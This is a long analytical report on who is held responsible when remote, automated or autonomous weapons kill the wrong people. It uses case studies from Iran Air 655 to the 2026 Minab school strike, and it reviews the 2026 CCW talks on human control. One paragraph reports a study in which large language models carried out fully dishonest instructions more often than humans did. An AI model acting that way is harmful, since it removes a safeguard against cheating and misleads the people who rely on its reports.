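Both mistakes come from looking only at the moment of the strike. People who see a gap find nobody in control at that moment, and people who build a crumple zone hold whoever is at the console responsible. One way to avoid both is to ask what each person knew, what she could have done and how much time she had. A sailor with a few seconds can often know and do very little, but the people who decided how much time he would get may have known and been able to do a great deal.

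### Kinds of distance

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, writing in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons mini-series* in 2017, distinguished four kinds of distance. Geographical distance is physical, and temporal distance is the time between the act and the death. Causal distance is the number of steps between them, and psychological distance is how remote the killing feels. The table applies these mostly to his examples.

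| Person | Physical | Temporal | Causal | Psychological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot who fires at a man on her screen | Thousands of kilometres | Usually under a minute | One missile | Often small; some pilots report post-traumatic stress |
| General who watches troops carry out an order | Any | Minutes | Several people | Can be small |
| Killer with a machete in Rwanda in 1994 | None | None | None | Great, if the victim is a "cockroach" to him |
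| Soldier who lays a mine | None at first | Up to decades | The victim's own step | Probably great |
| Crew that launches a loitering munition and goes off shift | Kilometres | Hours | The software's choice of target | Probably great |

Physical distance does not matter morally in itself. A killer who posts poisoned chocolates is as guilty as one who hands them over. But distance does change other things that matter, such as how much the killer can see.

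Causal distance is a more serious problem, because a long chain can divide the work so finely that nobody seems to have done enough to be responsible. Miller answers that people who knowingly contribute to a joint result are jointly responsible for it. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) also defends a form of collective responsibility. This approach suits weapons that hundreds of people design, test, buy and launch, but each of them may feel that the others are responsible unless the army also assigns specific duties to individuals.

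Leveringhaus thinks that delay and long causal chains do a further moral harm because they take away the chance to change one's mind. Killing is among the gravest things a person can decide to do, so people should be able to reconsider even when the target is lawful. He considers this a strong argument against weapons that carry out the whole attack by themselves. It applies to the crew that has gone off shift, but it also applies to an artillery crew during the half-minute its shell is in the air, when few people think the lost chance matters much. The objection gets stronger as the delay grows, and a working recall signal would answer most of it.

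*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) defends nearly the opposite view, that a responsibility gap can sometimes be good. Some choices involve a wrong whichever option one takes, and making them harms the people who choose, so there may be some value in letting a machine make them. This argument has some appeal for a hospital that must ration beds, but much less in war, where people's reluctance to kill helps limit killing.

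### Feeling responsible

Being responsible and feeling responsible can each occur without the other. A drone pilot who made no mistake may be haunted for years by a child who ran into view, while an official who signed an unlawful order is still responsible for it even if he never thinks of it again. Feelings still matter, because someone who expects to feel responsible will probably check more carefully before acting.

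The classic evidence on distance is Stanley Milgram's work at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers weren't told so. Milgram varied how close the victim was, with 40 volunteers in each version:

| Where the victim was | Volunteers who went on to the maximum shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 65% |
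| In another room, with audible protests | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| Within reach, with the volunteer pressing his hand on to the shock plate | 30% |

In another version, the volunteer did only a supporting task while somebody else worked the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Obedience was higher with this one extra causal step than at any physical distance in the table. Later researchers found that some volunteers had suspected the shocks were fake, which makes the exact figures doubtful.

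Rutchick, McManus and colleagues (2017), in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior*, tested the effect of distance created by technology. Participants believed that they were operating a machine that killed ladybirds, though it harmed none. Some were in the room with it, and others took part over a video link. Those on the link killed more. The experiment is useful because the remote group could still see what was happening, as a drone pilot can, but it involved insects, so the result may not apply to killing people.

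In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to bystanders. Each cadet worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a cautious one. The AI's advice swayed their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The study also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's act, both directly and indirectly. When asked, cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than without one. The indirect measure, however, showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases, which suggested that the hard choices still felt like their own.

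The largest effects come from experiments on dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the results of die rolls and could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among others who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75 per cent were honest when they wrote explicit rules for it, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they set it a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

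The machine made it easier to cheat without putting the lie into words. Weapons have settings that could work the same way. For instance, a looser match to the target profile finds more radars but also hits more buses, and a commander can choose it without ever giving an order to hit more buses. An army could apply the finding by making commanders state the expected number of wrong strikes before they choose a setting. The same research found that large language models were more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, so replacing the person who receives an order with a machine may remove a safeguard.

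Feeling less responsible doesn't always change what people do. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had participants divide money jointly with either a person or a computer. The kind of partner strongly affected how responsible participants felt, but its effect on their choices was small and statistically insignificant.

Onlookers also judge differently when a machine is involved. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) reports how people in the United States, Japan and Germany responded to Sparrow's story of the bombed column. Many were willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that a present-day machine can't bear blame. If the public thinks it can, a government facing a scandal can easily protect the people who made the decisions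 by blaming the machine.

These experiments support the claim that distance and delegation can make harmful acts easier, but they don't show how much easier in war. Participants rolled dice or killed insects for an hour, with no enemy, no training in the law and no comrades in danger. The cadets were the closest to real operators, but they were playing a role in a simulation where nobody could die. The effects could be weaker in war, because officers expect an investigation, or stronger, because they are exhausted and frightened and believe that the people on the screen would kill them. Pilots who watch a target for days may also feel closer to it than an artillery crew ten kilometres away feels to its target.

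The evidence on physical distance and on handing a task to a machine may apply to a crew that launches a munition and goes off shift, but none of these studies tested a delay of hours between the decision and the death.

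## Who was held to account when remote or automated weapons killed the wrong people?

Most of the well-documented cases are American, because US forces have launched many strikes and sometimes publish their inquiries. Four of these attacks, on an airliner in 1988, a hospital in 2015, a car in 2021 and a school in 2026, killed about 500 people in total. A person was in the loop each time, so nobody could blame the weapon for choosing the target. That makes these the easiest cases for the claim that people remain responsible.

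### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles launched when the plane was nine miles away, and all 290 people on board died less than a minute later.

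The Navy could reconstruct the error almost second by second because analysts could compare the crew's testimony with data from Aegis, the ship's combat system. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), a sailor queried the aircraft's transponder and got a reply in a military code that Iranian F-14s used. His equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He had left it set to the area around the airfield, so the reply may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

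Then another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's data showed it climbing. Rogers gave the order 20 to 30 seconds after the first of those reports. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the findings and saw no culpable conduct on board. He thought that Rogers would probably have fired even without the mistakes, since the aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was heading for the ship and ignored its warnings. Crowe judged Rogers's decision by "what was in his mind at the time", which is the Rendulic rule. His reasoning is fair to Rogers but gives little weight to the false altitude report, although he wrote that a climb or a descent could be a significant indicator and that nobody could say how far the report had influenced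 the decision.

Crowe also recommended that engineers consider making the ship's large displays show whether a contact is ascending or descending. If the old displays helped cause the misreading, some responsibility lay with the people who had designed and approved them years before. Crowe treated the displays as something to improve, not as a fault for which anyone should answer.

Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced that the errors had not come from negligence and that no one would be disciplined, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. The head of Central Command had given one officer a mild penalty, an administrative letter of censure. Carlucci agreed to cancel it on Crowe's advice, partly because such letters are meant to be private and this one could not be. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet,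 Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted a Commander Lustig for not checking what he told the captain. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

Iran first complained to the UN's civil aviation agency and then, dissatisfied, sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The recent settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal*. The judges never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful, because the two governments settled in February 1996, seven and a half years after it. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 per victim, and the rest went towards other disputes between the two countries. The United States expressed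 "deep regret" but did not concede that it or anyone on the ship had done wrong, and a clause states that the agreement is not a legal precedent.

### Kunduz and Kabul

In the early hours of 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired 211 shells at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had sent its coordinates to US forces. The crew circled overhead, watching people on its screens, and the shells landed a few seconds after the trigger was pulled. The officer who authorised the attack was on the ground nearby but could not see the building. He was relying on Afghan troops, who wanted the Americans to hit a compound that the Taliban had seized.

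The gunship had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites, and its data link failed in flight. When the crew entered the compound's coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio. The building they found was the hospital, about 400 metres from the right compound. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, which had the hospital on its list, but nobody there noticed the match. MSF phoned 12 minutes into the attack. By the time the officers at Bagram understood what was happening, the gunship had stopped firing.

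Central Command published its redacted inquiry, some 3,000 pages long, in April 2016. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that ranged from counselling to removal from command. The investigators found that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but no prosecutor charged anyone. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The Yugoslavia tribunal's test in the Galić case also covers recklessness, so a prosecutor applying it would at least have had to ask whether the crew, who knew that the building didn't match the coordinates, had accepted the risk of hitting something else.

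MSF wanted an outside inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body under Additional Protocol I. The commission needs the consent of the states concerned, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan gave it. The US military offered about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each wounded, plus money to rebuild the hospital. On average, the heirs of an Iran Air passenger received about 40 times as much as the family of a patient or nurse killed in Kunduz. Iran was willing to sue on behalf of its citizens, while the Afghan government was fighting a war with American help.

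The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. A drone team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, convinced that its driver was preparing another bombing and that the water containers he was loading held explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The team fired one missile as he parked at home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The missile arrived in less than a minute, and the people who ordered its launch had seen the car and the courtyard only on video.

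The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times traced Ahmadi's day using security-camera footage from his workplace. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case and found errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. A child was visible on the military's footage two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. The Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help to leave the country.

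Rogers had less than five minutes and the drone team had eight hours, yet the two cases ended in much the same way for the people who made the decisions. The extra time in Kabul may have done harm, because the team spent it collecting details that seemed to fit its initial suspicion.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials gave higher totals.

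The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers had produced the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and painted walls. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

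People had chosen the target before launch, and the missiles were probably in the air for an hour or two at most. But the building's classification had been wrong for about nine years, and the commanders who approved the target relied on it as though it were current.

Central Command managed its targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI and combines more than 150 kinds of data. Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it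 isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

According to these accounts, the wrong classification predated the use of Maven, and AI may have made people less likely to check it. Nobody has shown that AI chose the school, and the Tomahawks were not autonomous weapons. After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work says these have already caught some anomalies.

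The officials also blamed human decisions. The administration wanted more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the teams working to prevent civilian harm, which the Biden administration had built up after the Kabul strike. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and it did not review the Minab site. Such a review wasn't mandatory, and it is uncertain whether it would have caught the error.

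### What the United Nations found, and what the Pentagon has not published

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission also rejected the idea that a missile had strayed from the nearby base. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports its finding that the school was the intended point of impact. The State Department said it gave the report no credibility. The findings are not binding, but prosecutors could use the evidence later.

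The mission wrote that the United States had acted without properly verifying intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The American officials instead described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both accounts could be true of different stages of the planning, but they suggest different culprits, and only the Pentagon's records could show which is right.

Even if the mission is right, its finding would not be enough to convict anybody, because it attributes awareness of the risk to "the US" and a criminal court would need a particular person who had that awareness. The analyst who saw the new walls in 2019 may have had no part in the strike, and the officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note. The state can be responsible based on what its agents together knew or should have found out, so the case against the United States is much stronger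 than the case against any named officer.

No court is likely to settle the matter soon. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that would expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity.

Central Command opened its full inquiry in March, and officials said in September that it had been all but complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official responded that the investigation was continuing. By 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still given no official cause, according to a Russian news site's summary of reporting by The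 Atlantic. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and there is no public sign that anyone has been disciplined.

The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The clause is weak because the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. The Senate's draft has a similar aim, and negotiators were still working on a common text in October.

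### Deaths caused by a weapon that chose its own target

Landmines aside, no one in any country is publicly known to have been prosecuted over a death caused by a weapon that selected its own target. Hardly any such deaths have been investigated.

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Many newspapers reported this as the first time a robot had decided by itself to kill somebody.

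The panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and it gave no evidence that the drones were attacking by themselves on that occasion. The manufacturer, STM, maintained that the weapon attacks only when an operator presses a button. The panel's job was to monitor an arms embargo, so it was concerned with the drones having reached Libya at all. No criminal investigator examined who died and how, which would have required the memory of a recovered drone or testimony from the crew that launched it.

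In Ukraine, both armies use drones that can lose their signal and still finish an attack on a target an operator has chosen. Ukrainian developers have claimed that some of their drones found and hit vehicles that no person had chosen, but no inquiry has linked a named victim to such an attack.

Investigators have done much better with Russian drones flown by hand. In 2025 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around Kherson amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. It relied partly on drone-camera videos that Russian units had posted online. Video of a hand-flown drone pursuing a civilian along a street is good evidence of what the pilot meant to do, but footage from a drone that steered itself could look identical without proving anything about anyone's intention.

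Two accidents come closer to this kind of death. In 1989, during an exercise off the US coast, the Phalanx gun on USS El Paso shot down a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the rounds hit the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers at Lohatla. People often cite this as a killing by a robot, but the official explanation was a mechanical failure, and by that account the gun had not selected the soldiers as targets. The nearest wartime case, in which a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant White in 2003, also ended without punishment.

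### Why investigators could or could not assign blame

| Case | Separation between the decision and the deaths | Inquiry | Individuals | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Nine miles, under a minute | US Navy officers | One censure, later withdrawn | $131.8 million in a general settlement, with regret |
| Kunduz | Overhead, a few seconds for each shell | Central Command | 16 disciplined, none charged | About $6,000 per death, and money for the hospital |
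| Kabul | Remote by video, under a minute | Air Force inspector general | Nobody | Offer of condolence payments |
| Minab | Long range, probably up to two hours, on data about nine years out of date | Central Command, unpublished; UN mission | Nobody publicly | No responsibility accepted |

In these cases, investigators excused people because those people had believed, on the information in front of them, that the target was hostile. No published finding cleared anyone on the grounds that the victims were far away or died some time after the order. The cases can't show how often armies punish mistaken strikes in general, because they are famous and most involved either a great many deaths or persistent newspaper reporting.

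Good records therefore established the error much more reliably than guilt. The Vincennes data proved that the reports of a descent were wrong, but this also helped Rogers, because it confirmed that his crew had misinformed him. In Kunduz, the messages to Bagram showed that headquarters had the information that would have stopped the attack. The 2019 note about Minab shows that someone in the American system knew the site had changed, but the fact that it was in the wrong database may protect the officers who never saw it.

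Kunduz is the only one of the four cases in which several people lost their posts or received reprimands, and the only one in which investigators found that people had broken specific rules. Crowe thought that Rogers had acted as his rules required, and Said found no breach of law. If this pattern holds, written limits may do more for accountability than video. If an officer leaves a loitering munition searching for six hours under an order that allows two, an investigator can cite the broken rule, but if the order contains no limit, the officer can say that six hours seemed reasonable.

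A clear chain of command matters mostly for finding the right people to question. On the Vincennes, one captain gave the order, and its time was recorded to the second. At Minab, the target passed through analysts, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and each group could assume that an earlier one had checked what the building was. The contractor could also point to the government's data.

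The US military investigated itself in all four cases. Its officers have the advantage of understanding the equipment and having access to classified recordings. But in Kabul it took outside reporters to overturn the first official account, and the only published findings on Minab come from the UN mission, which had no access to the Pentagon's files.

The purpose a military sets for an inquiry also affects the result. In early December 2026 Army investigators finished examining an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. According to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, an official said the aim was to establish the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation. The Army recommended no discipline. A major wounded in the attack filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress and told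 the Associated Press that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working". Witnesses may speak more freely in the administrative inquiries that Bo and colleagues favour, because nobody is looking for a culprit. But an army that holds only this kind of inquiry will rarely find anyone to blame, even when the victims are its own soldiers.

### Did autonomy cause any of this?

Defenders of autonomous weapons can rightly point out that people were in the loop in all four attacks, so autonomy can't have caused these failures of accountability. Armies excuse honest mistakes whatever weapon their soldiers were using. A government that promises human approval of every strike is therefore promising very little about what happens after a bad one.

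Autonomy could still make some of these problems worse. Suppose Rogers had put Aegis into an automatic mode before the battle and it had shot down the airliner by itself. The sensors had the altitude right, so a rule that required the target to be descending would have spared the aircraft, while one that treated any unidentified aircraft on a closing course as hostile would have destroyed it. The log would show which rule applied, giving investigators better evidence than they had in 1988 from four sailors who wrongly believed the aircraft was descending.

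Investigators would find guilt harder to judge in the automatic version. The real inquiry could ask Rogers what he had believed about the aircraft and decide whether that belief was reasonable. If the system had fired automatically, nobody would have held any belief about the aircraft, so the investigators would have to ask who wrote the rule, who approved it, and whether Rogers knew when he switched modes that airliners used that corridor. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado pursued similar questions and found that the Patriot's criteria were too broad, and no one was punished for those either.

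Devitt's advance directives would make that trail easier to follow, especially if whoever activates the weapon also had to sign for the mistakes they expect it to make. Investigators could then test that expectation, even though the person held it hours before the attack and did not have a particular aircraft in mind.

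## What have governments agreed about human control and responsibility?

In 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, six years after they first agreed to discuss the subject, according to Digital Watch. One principle requires humans to keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the weapon, which no official did after the attacks on Iran Air 655, Kunduz, Kabul or Minab. Governments still had to agree which humans stay responsible and what an army must do to make that possible.

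### The sentence on responsibility

The expert group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 expanded the principle, stating that "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons. "Parties to armed conflict" includes rebel groups as well as governments. The draft ties responsibility to people's decisions, as the Nuremberg judges did with Rendulic, rather than to what the weapon does afterwards. Both a prosecutor and a commander who had activated a weapon carefully could therefore rely equally on this wording.

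Other paragraphs dealt with accountability. States must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and they should give operators training, written instructions and interfaces they can understand. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. An army would satisfy that wording by investigating itself, as the American military did in all four cases. Some delegations may have found even this too demanding. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on 3 September 2026 that he had reduced one of the closing paragraphs to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That was probably the paragraph on investigations, given its place in the text.

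Campaigners liked the sentence on responsibility but doubted that it could do much alone. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, argued that responsibility is only meaningful if people have meaningful control over the weapon. In the final session, Panama's delegate similarly called human control necessary for determining who would be legally responsible for a war crime. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) summarises a nearly opposite American view, that too much attention to technical control of the machine can obscure the rule that commanders and operators answer for lethal decisions.

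Each side has a point, because they hold people responsible for different things. A commander who controls only the launch can fairly answer for launching, as Himmelreich argues, so responsibility doesn't require control over each strike. But she must have understood what she was launching. If the army makes her sign for a weapon whose behaviour nobody has explained to her, the sentence on responsibility only helps to make her Elish's crumple zone.

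The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026 but probably on the 5th. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a meeting as if it were still the day its mandate ends, and Human Rights Watch says the meeting closed early the next morning.

The sentence on responsibility seems to have stayed in the text. When the chair presented the report a week later, he said it included measures on responsibility and accountability, and Human Rights Watch doesn't list the sentence among the losses. The United States, which wanted much else changed, had long held the view that the sentence expresses.

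### What the final week removed

The chair circulated a draft of the report in July and a revised one on the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half of the session left. The revision dropped a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he left the paragraph for future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted its removal.

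More text was removed before the adoption. The table compares the earlier drafts with the final report, based on accounts from the chair, Human Rights Watch and the delegates who spoke on the last day.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law to comply with | International law, in particular the law of war | The international law that applies in armed conflict |
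| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States shall refrain, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| The weapon's effects | States should ensure that commanders and operators understand them | They can be understood |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required of the weapon's functions | Removed |

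The apparently minor change to the row on effects may matter a good deal to an investigator. The chair said he made it because understanding is difficult to ensure. The old wording required a state to ensure that its operators knew what the weapon would do, while the new wording seems to require only that somebody could find out. When the major filed the error report without reading it, her state would have failed in its duty under the old wording, but under the new wording the report's existence might count in the state's favour.

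Human Rights Watch also regrets the loss of references to design and development. Under the 2019 principles, governments should consider responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle, which includes the engineers who set a target profile as well as the soldiers who use the weapon. According to the chair, the final report keeps some measures for various stages of the life cycle, so it doesn't leave developers out entirely.

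The narrower reference to law is probably less harmful than it sounds. Bangladesh had argued for the broader phrase because other rules, such as those on state responsibility and international crimes, may bear on an attack. Those rules apply whether or not the report mentions them. The new wording also resembles the CCW's preamble, which every member has accepted. The narrower wording would matter more if police forces acquired these weapons, because the report contains no guidance for them.

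Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for the cuts. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the same two governments and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made fundamental changes "at last minute".

Other states agreed with the two on at least one point. According to a United Nations transcript from earlier in the week, Canada welcomed the American wording on applicable law, Britain called it consistent with the convention's preamble, and Israel asked for a reference to the law of war alone.

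### What "control and human judgment" requires

By December 2025 the drafts no longer contained the word "meaningful", to the regret of campaigners. The last session's programme, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists a side event whose title ends "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

"Human control" then met opposition as well. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. In the last week the chair suggested "control and human judgment", which applies "human" to judgment rather than control.

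Israel's delegate said the word order mattered to her government because "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests that someone must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel thinks people can exercise judgment in the system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Portugal objected that control is inherently human, and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Britain answered that people exercise only some of the controls an army needs, and that others are built into the weapon or its surroundings. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that people exercise the control.

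These governments are closer on one point than their argument over word order suggests, since hardly anyone in the room held that a person must steer or watch the weapon throughout. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment during the whole operation. He said this seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

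On the last day, Türkiye stated that nothing in the text requires constant direct human control. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate also understood the references to control and human judgment to create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war. The chair agreed to record this permissive reading, and nobody in that sitting responded to it. This is only Türkiye's understanding, and other governments are free to read the report differently.

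In the air-base example, the crew switches the battery on at six and then goes to the shelter. This seems compatible with the report as Türkiye reads it, because people authorised the battery's limits before they left. The ICRC would also accept that nobody has to sit at the console, but it would ask whether the crew could anticipate and limit what the battery would hit. Under a published air route, with a target profile that an airliner might fit, the crew could not. The two readings agree about supervision but differ on how much the person must know at activation.

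The report lists measures in addition to the general requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the measures in the July version as largely the same as those in the December draft. Canada didn't regard them as obligations that all apply at once, because different situations call for different measures. The ICRC and Egypt insisted that every measure is required and only the details vary. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. Some of the measures were already weak. The ICRC pointed out that the draft called only for users to be able to restrict or deactivate the weapon, not for them to do so.

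Türkiye also read the passages that use "must" narrowly. It understood them to reflect existing duties that bind each state only as far as its own treaties do, and it refused to treat them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds every state. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I. On this view, the report adds nothing to either state's existing duties, even where its language is strongest. A commentary published by the Lieber Institute similarly concludes that the report does little more than reiterate the existing law of war.

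Before September, governments had no agreed description of the weapons they were discussing. A state that now claims its weapon needs no human judgment would be contradicting a text it accepted.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

Austria bases its argument for a treaty on these differences of interpretation. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that countries need legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The delegate added that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

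The ICRC accepts that existing law covers these weapons but wants additional rules. In its August paper, it urged states to start negotiating in 2027 and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It fears that police forces would use such weapons where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups would obtain and modify them. The consensus report does not include this ban.

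American officials make three arguments against new standards, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*. They say the law already requires human judgment wherever it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. They argue that a fixed standard would handicap armies whose opponents ignore it. They also say that commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons are already accountable for them.

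According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, the United States told the group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that no existing rule requires and that states interpret differently. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules in detail, along with practical measures for applying them.

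The last argument is right about the facts, as the readings by Türkiye, Bangladesh and the ICRC show. It is a weaker reason for avoiding a treaty, because negotiators routinely define disputed terms. Anyone who claims that existing law suffices also has to address the questions it leaves open. Governments disagree about whether an attack begins at activation or at each strike, and about whether a state is responsible for a malfunction. Spelling out the rules, as Washington proposes, would mean settling those disagreements. The September report doesn't settle them, and neither would a treaty based only on that report.

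The worry about opponents is harder to answer, because a country that accepted a strict limit could be at a disadvantage against one that hadn't, especially in air defence. This is a better argument against requiring a human veto over every interception than against banning weapons that search for and attack people.

Russia goes further than the United States. According to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction and thought these weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. He called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. That would leave the requirement with very little content, because a state whose weapon had gone wrong would itself judge whether it had kept enough control. Russia still welcomed the report and asked for the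 group's work to continue as a forum for discussion.

At the same meeting, China welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everybody. It took no position there on whether the rules should be binding, and neither did Britain. Britain called the report a significant milestone and the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and asked for a new mandate that could command broad support. Its delegate had been more specific in the drafting sessions, where he or she wanted the text to follow the person whom the law addresses, from that person's judgment about an attack's expected effects to the measures that put the judgment into practice, and warned against focusing on a single moment in a weapon's life.

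### Two more years

Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Although that is a majority, the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block a mandate to negotiate.

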